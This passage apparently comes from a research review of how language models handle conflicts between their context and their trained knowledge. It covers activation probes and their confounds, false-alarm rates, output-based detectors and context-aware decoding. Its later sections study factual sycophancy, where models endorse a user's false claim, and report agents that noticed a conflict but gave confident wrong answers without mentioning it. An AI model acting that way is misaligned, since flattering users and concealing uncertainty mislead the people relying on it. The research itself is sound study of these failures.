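Each of these probes produces one classification for a short answer. A model that reasons at length may meet a contradiction partway through and base the rest of its answer on the wrong claim. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a probe that classifies every token as the model writes it. They used three models with 7 to 11 billion weights that accept both images and text, so a conflict can arise between the image and the text, or between either one and the model's memory.

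Tang and colleagues distinguish a conflict in the input from one that affects the reasoning. A prompt may contradict the model's memory without the contradiction coming up in the answer. They had another language model mark the passages in more than 7,500 answers where a conflict did come up. Depending on the model, 78% to 90% of the answers contained at least one such passage, but only 4% to 7% of the tokens were in one. They then trained the probe to assign each token to one of the three kinds of conflict or to none.

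The best-known figures from this work are AUROCs of 93% to 99% for a linear probe. They come from giving each marked stretch the highest score of any token in it, which requires knowing where the stretch begins and ends. A detector that runs while the model is writing doesn't have that information, so the scores for individual tokens are a better guide to how it would perform. For conflicts between text and memory, the linear probe's token-level AUROC was 92% to 97%, and it caught 75% to 94% of the relevant tokens at a false-positive rate of 10%.

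Conflicts that involved memory and an image were harder to detect. In the simplest test, where the probe only had to tell whether a token was part of a conflict, it missed 46.6% of all conflict tokens and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. Tang and colleagues attribute most of the misses to tokens that fall within a stretch marked as conflict but show little sign of it on their own.

The probe identified text-memory conflicts with 100% accuracy in two of the models when its token predictions were added up over a whole answer. It may have recognised the type of task rather than the conflict, because each prompt contained only one kind of conflict and the text-memory prompts were the only ones that did not depend on an image. In the 7-billion-weight models, the signal was strongest in layers 15 to 22, somewhat past the middle of the network, as was the signal for the choice of source in Llama3-8B.

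### What the probe has learned

A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations differ between two groups of prompts, but not why they differ. In NQ-Swap, the conflict prompts contain altered passages and the rest contain original ones. Substitution often makes a passage inconsistent or less fluent, so a probe could learn to detect these flaws even if the model has no memory of the fact in question.

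The probe performs at chance on the early layers, so it is probably not relying on particular words. But it could still be picking up incoherence in the passage rather than a conflict with the model's training, because detecting incoherence also takes some processing and that signal could appear in the middle layers too.

A direct control would compare altered passages about facts the model knows with altered passages about facts it does not know. Both sets are equally odd, but only the first set contradicts the model's memory. If the probe flags both equally often, it is detecting altered text rather than conflict. The reverse test would use genuine passages that contradict a false memory, such as the passage that names Otto Preminger as the producer of *The Cardinal*. Only a probe that detects conflict should respond to that passage.

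Even this comparison is imperfect, because the facts a model knows tend to be about better-known subjects. The cleanest comparison would give identical prompts to two copies of a model, only one of which had learned the facts. *Where Knowledge Collides* used a similar setup, with invented biographies, to study contradictions within the weights.

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Laraspata and colleagues report such a test, but the reproduction allows a rough check. It used all 4,746 pairs in NQ-Swap, and Llama3-8B is unlikely to know every answer. When it doesn't know the original answer, neither passage contradicts that answer in its memory more than the other does, so a probe that responded only to conflict would have to guess. If the model knows a share $k$ of the answers, the best possible accuracy for such a probe is

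$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = \frac{1+k}{2}$$

A probe accuracy of 80% would require the model to answer at least 60% of the questions correctly from memory, and 90% would require at least 80%. If the model's closed-book accuracy were lower, the probe would have to be using something other than disagreement with memory.

A different confound affects the probe in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), which is part of a system called ProbeRAG. The system breaks retrieved documents into single statements, and the probe classifies each one by whether it conflicts with the model's memory. Its training data come from a dataset for editing facts in models, which pairs true statements with altered ones. The probe was right 97% to 98% of the time on new examples from that dataset and 80% to 89% of the time on three others. But the conflicting statements in training were also false, so the probe may detect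 false or improbable statements rather than conflicts. A true statement can conflict with the model's memory when that memory is wrong or out of date.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends training a second classifier on features of the prompt alone, such as its length, keywords and any years it mentions, and counting only the probe's advantage over this baseline as evidence about the model's internal state. The paper notes that most probing studies omit this control. Brink and colleagues ran a similar one, in which classifiers given only the text of the passages reached a macro-F1 of 0.65 to 0.67, compared with 0.91 to 0.92 for the main probe at the first generated token. The text alone is therefore partly predictive, but the activations add about 25 percentage points.

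Among these studies, Yen comes closest to holding the text constant. Yen changed one year in each of several short biographies of famous people, then told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to split the biographies into separate factual claims and correct any errors. The model restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. Both groups came from altered biographies and followed the same instruction, so odd text, the main confound, could not explain a difference between them. This comparison tests whether the model used its training or the input, rather than whether the two conflict.

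Yen applied a probe trained only on NQ-Swap to these claims. How well it transferred depended on the layer. It separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 28, the last layer, but only 0.53 at layer 22 and 0.63 at layer 20, where the probe had been most accurate on NQ-Swap itself.

Yen then scored the same claims with 1,000 random directions. At layer 28, the middle 95% of these directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91. An AUROC of 0.09 indicates as much separation as 0.91, but with the direction reversed. Evidently, a random direction can separate the groups quite well when the claims are few and very similar. After Yen corrected for having tested 21 layers, the probe beat random directions only at layer 28, and only under two of the three ways of drawing the random directions. A probe trained directly on the claims scored at least 0.98 at every layer, but a similar probe was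 just as good at identifying which version of a biography a claim came from.

At layer 28, the NQ-Swap probe may still respond to more than the difference between copying and recalling. When Yen compared copied and recalled details in biographies without an altered year, the probe reached only 0.67 at that layer. Yen treats this comparison as merely indicative because the two sets of claims differ in other ways.

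A result that seemed to be about conflict may depend partly on something else in the prompts, as with the steering direction that Lou and colleagues learned from irrelevant passages. Conflict probes may still be detecting conflict, but so far their scores don't separate it well from altered, false or unfamiliar text.

### How many alarms would be real

Researchers usually test probes on equal numbers of prompts with and without a conflict. In ordinary use, most prompts probably don't contradict anything the model has learned. If conflicts are rare, even a probe that responds only to conflict, and not to other features of the prompt, would raise many false alarms.

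Suppose that a probe catches 90% of conflicts (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of other prompts (its specificity), and that 5% of prompts contain a conflict. Out of 1,000 prompts, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict (50 prompts) | 45 | 5 |
| No conflict (950 prompts) | 95 | 855 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms are real, or about 32%. In general, with sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and a share $\pi$ of prompts with a conflict, the share of real alarms is

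$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

If conflicts made up 1% of prompts, the share of alarms that are real would fall to about 8%. The AUROC would not show this drop because it does not depend on how common conflicts are. For 90% of alarms to be real at the original conflict rate of 5%, the probe could raise only 5 false alarms in 950 prompts without a conflict, a specificity of about 99.5%.

The 5% is an assumption about prompts, but the same problem appears in measured data for the long-reasoning detector. Conflict tokens made up 4.2% to 7.4% of the text in the answers Tang and colleagues collected, depending on the model. If the probe catches 53.4% of them and wrongly flags 11.3% of the other tokens, about 17% to 27% of the flagged tokens belong to a conflict. That share would probably be lower in everyday use, because their prompts were designed to provoke conflicts.

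A detector like this can still be useful if its alarms are easy to check. In the example with 1,000 prompts, 32% of flagged prompts contain a conflict, compared with 5% of all prompts, and only 5 of the 860 unflagged prompts contain one. A system could run a slower check on only the 140 flagged prompts.

Letting the alarm change the answer directly is riskier. ProbeRAG marks the statements that its probe flags, and its developers train the model to pay more attention to them. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, a probe that was right 86.7% of the time raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1 score on a test of faithfulness to the context from 61.7 without a probe to 74.4, while a probe that guessed at random lowered it slightly, to 60.3. But the test measures how well the model follows the document. If the document is wrong and the model's memory is right, a correct alarm would push the model towards the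 wrong answer.

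## Detecting a conflict from the model's outputs

Probes need a model's activations, which people who use a commercial model over the internet can't see. Other methods need only the text a model writes or the probabilities it gives to tokens. The simplest is to ask a question twice, once with the context and once without. If a model answers "Warsaw" on its own and "London" after reading the false sentence, the context has changed its answer.

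As in other conflict tests, the model's closed-book answer has to be stable. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) ask each closed-book question both in free form and as multiple choice, and keep only the questions where the two answers agree.

The comparison misses any conflict in which the model answers from memory despite the context, since it then answers "Warsaw" both times. To catch those cases, a second model can compare the closed-book answer with the context itself. *ParamMute* (2025) has a language model grade each pair as no conflict, somewhat conflict or high conflict. Its grades agreed with human ones 90.4% of the time, and most disagreements involved the middle grade. But the grader also saw the correct answers, which a system in ordinary use would not have.

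An unreliable judge model can make conflicts seem to matter more than they do. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open models turn database records, some true and some altered, into sentences. One model wrote that the Battle of White Mountain took place in 1620, the true date, although its record said 2013. Such cases were rare. On a five-point scale for faithfulness, sentences from altered records scored 0.049 points lower than those from true records when Kimi K3 was the judge, and 0.177 points lower when DeepSeek V4 Pro was. On held-out examples, agreement with human raters was 0.71 for Kimi and 0.35 for DeepSeek, where 1 is perfect, so DeepSeek's bias probably explains most of the larger effect.

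### Measuring how far the context moves the answer

With access to token probabilities, an observer can measure a shift even when the most likely answer stays the same. The usual measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $P$ is the model's distribution over answers without the context and $Q$ the distribution with it, their average is $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$ and

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\log_2\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}$$

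The result is 0 bits if the two distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no answer in common.

Suppose that without the false sentence a model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.90, "London" 0.02 and everything else 0.08. With the sentence, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.62 and 0.08. The averages are 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08. The first sum is about 0.45 bits and the second about 0.29, so the divergence, which is their mean, is about 0.37 bits.

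A large divergence can also mean that the document supplied an answer the model lacked. Suppose a model hasn't learned who the mayor of a small town is. It gives the right name a probability of 0.02 and spreads the rest thinly over hundreds of others. A document then raises the right name to 0.90 and lowers the others in proportion. The divergence is about 0.69 bits, nearly twice that of the Poland example, although the model had no answer from training for the document to contradict.

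The closed-book distribution helps tell these cases apart because it strongly favours one answer in the Poland example and none in the mayor example. High divergence with a confident closed-book answer is therefore better evidence of conflict than divergence alone. Even this combination misses conflict in a model that ignores its context, because the model's distributions with and without the context are nearly the same.

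In real data, the divergences for conflicting and agreeing passages overlap a good deal. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, measured the largest divergence at any token in each of Llama3-70B's answers. This maximum averaged 0.45 on the contradicting passages of NQ-Swap and 0.28 on passages that the researchers had altered to agree with the model's own answer. A reading of 0.37 would fall about halfway between these averages.

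Changing the instruction instead of the passage may give a more specific signal of conflict. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) replaced "answer using the passage" with an instruction to ignore it, and measured how much less likely the model's original answer became. Across six models, the median effect was 59% smaller with the original passage than with one containing a substituted answer. The effect of replacing the passage with an unrelated one differed by only 31% between these two cases. They used this finding to design a decoding method, not a detector, but it suggests that a detector could compare the answer's likelihood under the two instructions.

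### Entropy, persuasion and facts that change

Divergence at a single token can be misleading because "Warsaw" and "The capital is Warsaw" start differently but mean the same. Semantic entropy avoids this by comparing whole answers. The model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. If there are $V$ groups $g_1, \dots, g_V$, the estimate is

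$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log p(g_v \mid x)$$

where $p(g_v \mid x)$ is the total probability of the sampled answers in group $v$ for the prompt $x$. A high value suggests that the model has no settled answer. That might be because it learned several versions of a fact or because it learned none.

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, combined this with a measure of how much a context changes the model's answers. They sample ten answers without the context and ten with it, group each set by meaning, and average the differences between the groups. If there are $R$ groups without the context and $U$ with it, the coherent persuasion score is

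$$CP(c) = \frac{1}{RU}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\text{KL}(p_{g_r}, p_{g_u})$$

Here $p_g$ is the average token distribution of the answers in a group, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Each of the two sums in the Jensen-Shannon formula is also a KL divergence.

Their question set has 2,500 static facts, 2,495 that change over time and 694 that people dispute. They estimated how changeable a fact is by counting its edits on Wikidata, a public database, and found disputed facts by looking for edits that other users had reversed in controversial Wikipedia articles. Each question came with two contexts supporting different answers. All three models, each with about 7 billion weights, adopted the context's answer most often for static facts. Llama-2 adopted it in 78% of static cases, 61% of changing ones and 64% of disputed ones.

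Among the changing facts, the number of edits had a correlation of −0.27 with Llama-2's persuasion score. The correlation was 0.10 for the subject's popularity and 0.003 for semantic entropy, so the model's uncertainty did not predict whether a context would change its answers. In her later overview, Augenstein calls changeability the strongest and most consistent negative indicator of persuasion, ahead of popularity. This is a problem for systems that retrieve documents, because a document is less likely to change the model's answer about the facts that most often need updating.

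Marjanović and colleagues suggest that a fact is harder to override with context when the training data contains several versions of it. That may be right, but without a context the models answered only 7% to 13% of the static and changing questions correctly. Much of the measured persuasion may therefore be models taking from the context an answer they didn't have, as in the mayor example. A regression with edits, popularity and semantic entropy also explained only about 14% of the variation in persuasion, far too little to predict what will happen on a particular prompt.

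### Asking the model whether there is a conflict

A user can also ask the model whether there is a conflict. In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write short texts about roughly 9,000 subjects and then replaced a name, date or other detail in each text. They showed the model either its own text or the altered one and asked, "Does the given context conflict with what you know?"

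When the model reported a conflict, it was right 99.9% of the time, but it detected only 14.4% of the conflicts. When it had to reason before answering, it detected 63.9%, and its reports were still almost always right. A four-step prompt had it recall what it knew about the subject and check the text sentence by sentence. This raised the detection rate to 72.8%, but only 89.3% of its reports were right.

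Half the texts in the test were altered. If only 5% of texts contained a conflict, about 96% of the conflicts flagged with ordinary reasoning would be real, but only about 30% of those flagged with the four-step prompt. Even the 96% is probably too high, because the model wrote all the unaltered texts itself and so was unlikely to flag them. Zhao and colleagues, who favour activation probes, criticise the multi-step method as inefficient.

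The model did worse when it had to locate the conflict or report both answers. When asked for one answer from the context and one from its own knowledge, it got both right in 3.1% of cases. A more detailed prompt raised this to 56.9%.

Newer models can still perform poorly on such judgements. Kochelka and colleagues asked nine models to classify the records as factual, fictional or counterfactual. Accuracy ranged from 33%, which is chance, to 54%, and larger models did better. The records concerned local Czech and Slovak facts, so many of the errors probably reflect missing knowledge rather than a failure to notice a contradiction.

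A model may also recognise a conflict when asked but not mention it otherwise. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two incompatible personas. When asked whether the personas were compatible, the models pointed out the conflict in 96% of replies, though they often described it only as a tension. In half of their replies to ordinary tasks, they didn't mention it. Both personas were in the prompt, so the result applies only by analogy to conflicts between training and input.

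Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues found something similar in agents, systems that let a model search, run code and work in many steps. They tested agents built on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models. Some of the more accurate agents recognised a conflict while they worked, then gave a wrong final answer without mentioning any uncertainty. Telling the agents to be more open about uncertainty often made them disclose it more, but also made them less accurate. So a final answer that doesn't mention a conflict is weak evidence that the agent met none.

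### Using the difference to change the answer

The comparison with and without context can also steer the output. Context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, boosts tokens that the context made more likely. At each step, the model computes logits $z_c$ with the context and $z_0$ without it, and chooses the next token from

$$\text{softmax}\left[(1+\alpha)\,z_c - \alpha\,z_0\right]$$

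CAD divides each token's probability with the context by its probability without it, raises this ratio to the power $\alpha$, and multiplies the token's probability with the context by the result. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Ordinary decoding corresponds to $\alpha = 0$, and Shi and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ for conflicts. On NQ-Swap, CAD raised the accuracy of LLaMA-30B, an early open model, from 9.6% to 37.7%.

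CAD can do harm when the context agrees with the model's own answer. If adding the context raises the probability of "Warsaw" from 0.90 to 0.92, CAD hardly boosts it. But a stray word that rises from 0.001 to 0.02 gets a twentyfold boost and ends up with a probability of about 0.3. Wang, Prasad and colleagues found that CAD raised Llama3-70B's accuracy from 51.6% to 79.6% on contradicting passages but lowered it from 88.2% to 64.0% on agreeing ones.

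AdaCAD sets $\alpha$ at each token to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, so it changes little where they agree. It kept accuracy at 86.4% on the agreeing passages but reached only 62.8% on the contradicting ones. One likely reason for the lower score is that the divergence, and therefore the correction, is small when a model mostly ignores a passage.

Both methods favour the context whether or not it is true. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show this by writing the whole family of methods as

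$$q(y) \propto P(y)^{1-\tau}\,Q(y)^{\tau}$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are again the distributions without and with the context. At $\tau = 0$ the model uses only its memory, and $\tau = 1$ is ordinary decoding with the context. CAD with $\alpha = 1$ has $\tau = 2$, and AdaCAD has a $\tau$ between 1 and 2. Jiang and colleagues' alternative, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), can also go below 1. It compares the highest probability in each distribution and moves towards the more confident one, by an amount equal to the divergence. The Poland example then gives:

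| Method | Warsaw | London | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Context, ordinary decoding | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| CAD, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.01 | 0.99 | <0.01 |
| AdaCAD, $\alpha = 0.37$ | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| ARR, $\tau = 0.63$ | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Jiang and colleagues gave four open models false passages about facts that each model had answered correctly without a passage. Ordinary decoding gave the right answer in 1% to 5% of cases. CAD, AdaCAD and two similar methods never exceeded 3.3%. ARR reached 16% to 33%, but still failed in at least two thirds of cases. Confidence is an imperfect guide to which answer is true, because a well-written false passage can make a model more confident in the false answer than it is in the one it remembers.

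On ordinary search questions with correct passages, ARR lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 60.4% to 48.4% but raised Llama3-8B's from 31.6% to 36.4%. CAD lowered Qwen2.5-7B's to 21.9% and Llama3-8B's to 14.8%. Some of the loss came from how the answers were worded, because the test accepted only exact matches. With strong contrast, Llama3-8B tended to keep writing after the correct answer, and Qwen2.5-7B tended to stop too soon, giving "Greenland" instead of "Greenland shark".

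*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) addresses contexts that are merely unhelpful. Such contexts made models, including GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 under ordinary decoding, abandon correct answers. The method uses the closed-book distribution, which is the model's prediction without the context, when it is confident and diverges little from the prediction with the context. Both conditions are required because the two distributions can also be similar when the model is unsure with and without the context. Otherwise the method uses the context, and it contrasts the two distributions for only 1% to 2% of tokens. In a small test with misleading passages, though, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 50% without the passage to 29% with it, and the method raised it only to 31%.

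Lee and colleagues compared several of these methods on six models with up to 14 billion weights. CAD gained 7.8 points on contradicting passages but lost 2.1 on ordinary ones, while AdaCAD gained 3.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.1 on ordinary ones. Averaged over both kinds of passage, Tao and Agrawal's method performed about as well as ordinary sampling. Lee and colleagues' own method, which contrasts the prompt with two altered versions, one with the opposite instruction and one with an unrelated passage, gained 7.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues warn that their method also makes a model follow false passages, so a system should check its documents first. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* summarises a broader comparison of techniques for handling context, which found that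 none was clearly best.

### What each method needs, costs and misses

| Method | Needs | Approximate cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare answers with and without context | Text | 2 calls, more to check stability | Misses conflicts if the model keeps its answer |
| Compare closed-book answer with the context | Text and a grader | 2 calls | Depends on the grader |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Token probabilities | 2 runs | Confuses learning with conflict |
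| Semantic entropy | Sampled answers with probabilities | 10 samples plus grouping | Does not look at what the context claims |
| Coherent persuasion score | Full token distributions | 20 samples plus grouping | Confuses learning with conflict |
| Ask the model | Text | 1 call, or several steps | Misses many conflicts |
| CAD, AdaCAD and ARR | Token probabilities at every step | 2 runs per token | Can favour the wrong source |
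| Lee and colleagues' method | Token probabilities at every step | 3.1 times the generation time | Follows false passages |

For a model that returns only text, comparing its closed-book answer with the context seems the best choice, since it can catch conflicts that the model ignores or doesn't report. The decoding methods require the full set of token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. They also apply their correction to every prompt. *Understanding the Interplay* reports that conflicts are rare in the documents real systems retrieve, so even small losses on ordinary passages could outweigh the gains.

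No method in the table can show which source is right. If Poland had moved its capital to London after the model's training ended, the probabilities in the example could be the same, and ARR would pull the model back towards an outdated answer.

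## What happens inside a model that gives in to a user's false claim

The false statement in a prompt is often the user's opinion, such as "I think the capital of Poland is London." A model shows factual sycophancy if it endorses a false claim that it would reject when asked neutrally. This is a context-memory conflict in which the model follows the context, and the reply alone doesn't show how the model handled the correct answer. The model may never have retrieved "Warsaw". It may have retrieved it but given "London" a higher logit, or it may have actively lowered the logit of "Warsaw". It is a separate question whether the model agrees in order to gain approval or because it treats the opinion as evidence.

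### From layer to layer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven open models of about 7 billion weights on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. Before each question, they added a sentence in which the user favored a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models picked the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). These rates overstate factual sycophancy because they include questions that a model gets wrong even without the user's opinion.

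To see when the user's answer gains the upper hand, the researchers applied the logit lens to every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and read off the logits of the four options. They then rescaled them into a decision score:

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

Here $l_x$ is the logit of option $x$, and $l_{\max}$ and $l_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest of the four logits. The option with the highest logit always scores 1 and the one with the lowest scores 0.

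Up to about layer 10 of 32, the model favoured neither the right answer nor the user's, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. The two conditions diverged around layers 16 to 19. The model developed a strong preference for the right answer when the opinion was absent, but came to favour the user's answer when it was present, and that answer was dominant from about layer 19.

With an opinion in the prompt, the average score never showed a strong preference for the right answer at any layer. Wang and colleagues write that the opinion prevents this preference from emerging. This doesn't fit the word "overridden", which suggests that the model first settles on the right answer and then abandons it. However, the average could hide individual questions on which the right answer led for a few layers.

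The score can't show whether the right answer's logit fell. Suppose that without the opinion the right answer has a logit of 8, the user's answer 5 and the other two 3 and 2, so the right answer scores 1. If the opinion raises the user's answer to 14 and changes nothing else, the right answer's score falls to (8 − 2)/(14 − 2) = 0.5, although its logit is still 8. Ortu and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the logits of both answers grew together, but the logit of the context's answer grew more. The same could be true here, and a plot of the raw logits would show whether it is.

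The researchers also measured how much the opinion changed the lens's whole next-token distribution. This change became large only in the last layers, after the decision score had shifted, and they conclude that sycophancy arises in two stages. However, a single gradual process could produce the same pattern, because the decision score magnifies even tiny differences between the four options, while the distribution measure responds only once those options have a substantial share of the total probability.

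Their causal test does not establish where in the model the choice happens. Replacing an activation in the run that included the opinion with one from the neutral run cut Llama's agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. But they made the swap at layer 32, the last layer, where the activation already contains a nearly finished answer. Swaps around layers 16 to 19 would better show where the opinion takes effect.

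### Agreeing with a true claim and with a false one

If the model no longer represents the right answer when it agrees, its activations should look the same whether the user is right or wrong. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared the two cases in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. For example, the user says that 18 − 12 is 5, or that it is 6, and the model repeats the user's number. They used only questions that the model answers correctly when asked neutrally, and computed a direction for each kind of agreement by subtracting average activations.

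In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. Each direction also affected the output separately. For example, adding the sycophantic direction made the model accept more false claims but hardly changed how often it accepted true ones. The directions diverged similarly in four other models, the largest with 70 billion weights.

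The middle layers therefore carry information about whether the user is right, even when the reply agrees with the user in both cases. But these replies came from templates, and the unsteered model almost never accepted the false claims. The activations therefore mostly show how a model processes a false agreement placed in its own turn, and may differ from those of a model that gives in by itself. Vennemeyer and colleagues reduce this concern by reporting that the separation also holds in untemplated conversations where the user only implies the false claim.

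### What a sycophancy detector has to rule out

A probe for sycophancy can easily learn to detect agreement rather than sycophancy. If its training data contrast replies that accept false claims with replies that correct them, only the sycophantic examples agree with the user. A probe that detects agreement could score perfectly on such data, but it would also flag the model whenever it correctly agreed with a user.

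The remedy is to include replies that agree with a true claim among the negative examples. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) did this in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, using Vennemeyer and colleagues' data and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Such replies made up 29% of the negatives in their training set. Detection worked best at layer 19, the layer where the user's answer became dominant in Wang and colleagues' experiment on the same model.

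Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.976 on new examples of the same kind and 0.879 on arithmetic, which was not in its training data. To judge these figures, it helps to know what a detector of mere agreement would score. It would rank every sycophantic reply above every disagreement and tie with every genuine agreement. A tie counts as half, so if genuine agreements make up a share $g$ of the negatives,

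$$\text{AUROC} = (1-g) + \frac{g}{2} = 1 - \frac{g}{2}$$

With $g = 0.29$, a detector of mere agreement would score 0.855. The probe clearly beat that on familiar kinds of question, but only narrowly on arithmetic, assuming a similar share of genuine agreements there. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not measure how well the probes separate sycophantic from genuine agreement, and that the scores may partly reflect the echo. A test in which all the negatives are genuine agreements would settle this, because a detector of mere agreement would then score 0.5.

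There is a second shortcut. In these data every sycophantic reply is false and every other reply is true, so a detector of false statements would also score perfectly. Ruling it out takes replies that wrongly reject a true claim:

| Reply | Agrees with the user | False | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a false claim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts a true claim | Yes | No | No |
| Corrects a false claim | No | No | No |
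| Rejects a true claim | No | Yes | No |

A probe has to combine the two properties only if it is trained and tested on all four rows. The general conflict probes discussed earlier had a similar problem with altered text.

### Whether giving in is a single behaviour

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, argue that sycophancy has several internal forms. They gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations involving social pressure, each under a neutral prompt and three personas: one that agrees out of warmth, one that flatters to gain approval and one that avoids conflict. From layer 14 on, a linear probe identified the persona perfectly. A language model given only the replies sorted them into five categories with 57.8% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. It correctly identified the flattering persona in 72.0% of cases and the conflict-avoiding one in 18.7%.

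The perfect score is unsurprising, since each persona had its own system prompt and the activations could reflect that text. The better evidence comes from situations without a persona, where a probe still separated the three forms with 96.7% accuracy. But each form had to be induced by different situations, and Jain and colleagues concede that the probe may be detecting patterns in their wording. Removing the directions specific to each form also had less than 7% of the effect of erasing the whole layer's activation. The three forms are distinguishable in one model's activations, but the evidence that they are separate mechanisms is weak. The study doesn't measure whether the right answer remains available in any of the three forms.

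### From token to token

A tendency can also change over the course of a long answer, because the model runs through all its layers again for each new token. Each sentence it writes becomes part of its context and can push the next sentence further in the same direction. A change at layer 19 is therefore different from a change in the fifth sentence, since writing that sentence involves many passes through layer 19.

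Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the sentences that commit a model to the user's wrong answer. They tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on school science questions. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts. Each test conversation first established a personal stake or self-doubt, and then the user suggested a wrong answer.

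Their method is the counterfactual rollout. They cut the model's reasoning off before a given sentence, let the model finish it 20 times, and count how many of the continuations end in the right answer. Then they do the same with the sentence included. The importance of sentence $k$ is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{Imp}(s_k) = \text{acc}(s_1, \dots, s_{k-1}) - \text{acc}(s_1, \dots, s_k)$$

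If 18 of 20 continuations are right without a sentence and 6 of 20 are right with it, the sentence's importance is 0.6. A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 is a sycophantic anchor, and one with an importance of −0.5 or less is a correct anchor. The method took more than 200,000 continuations for 509 conversations of about 20 sentences each.

In one conversation, the user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first clearly favours the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but in its fifth sentence it refers to the village and says it is leaning towards the user's answer. The log ratio of the two answers' probabilities drops from +5.4 to −2.4. If these are natural logarithms, the odds go from about 220 to 1 in favour of the right answer to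 about 11 to 1 against it.

It is less clear how typical this is. The researchers counted 1,462 sycophantic anchors in the 8-billion-parameter model. Strong anchors appeared in 87% of the 101 conversations that ended in agreement and 13% of the 408 others, so the conversations that had any contained about ten each on average. Accuracy can't fall by half ten times unless it keeps recovering in between, so many of these traces must swing back and forth instead of changing at one decisive sentence.

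The researchers then trained linear probes to tell the kinds of sentence apart from the activation at each sentence's last token. They also trained probes at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, to see how much of the signal was already there. All figures are balanced accuracies, for which chance is 50%:

| Model | Sycophantic vs correct anchor | Sycophantic anchor vs neutral | Correct anchor vs neutral | End of prompt | End of sycophantic anchor |
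|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84.6% | 77.5% | 64.0% | 55.1% | 72.9% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 79.3% | 75.5% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 78.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.1% | 73.2% | 70.1% | 63.2% | 74.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 73.8% | 76.9% | 70.6% | 68.3% | 76.8% |

Duszenko and colleagues conclude from the last two columns that sycophancy builds up gradually during generation and isn't determined by the prompt. This fits the Llama model well. In the other three, the probe's accuracy was already more than halfway from chance to its eventual level before the model wrote a word. In these models, the prompt seems to create a leaning that the reasoning then strengthens. The researchers also tracked the build-up closely only over the 30 tokens before the end of the anchor, about one or two sentences. Over that stretch, accuracy rose five to eight times as fast in the last five tokens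 as in the first five.

A probe may also detect what the model has just written. In the preprint, Duszenko (2026) compares the probes with a classifier that sees only the words of each sentence. With a lower importance threshold of 0.2, the probe scored 15.2 points higher than the classifier in the Llama model, about the same in the two Qwen models and 8.7 points lower in Falcon. Duszenko suggests that Falcon, which is only partly a transformer, stores the information in components that the probes did not read. However, the paper gives conflicting scores for the Falcon probe at layer 34, with 79.3% in one place and exactly 50% in another.

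*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked both kinds of change in three other open models using a tuned lens. This version of the logit lens first applies a learned correction to each layer's vector and is more reliable in early layers. The last layer already leaned towards the suggested answer at the first output token. The lean was weaker when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, even though the model had not yet done any.

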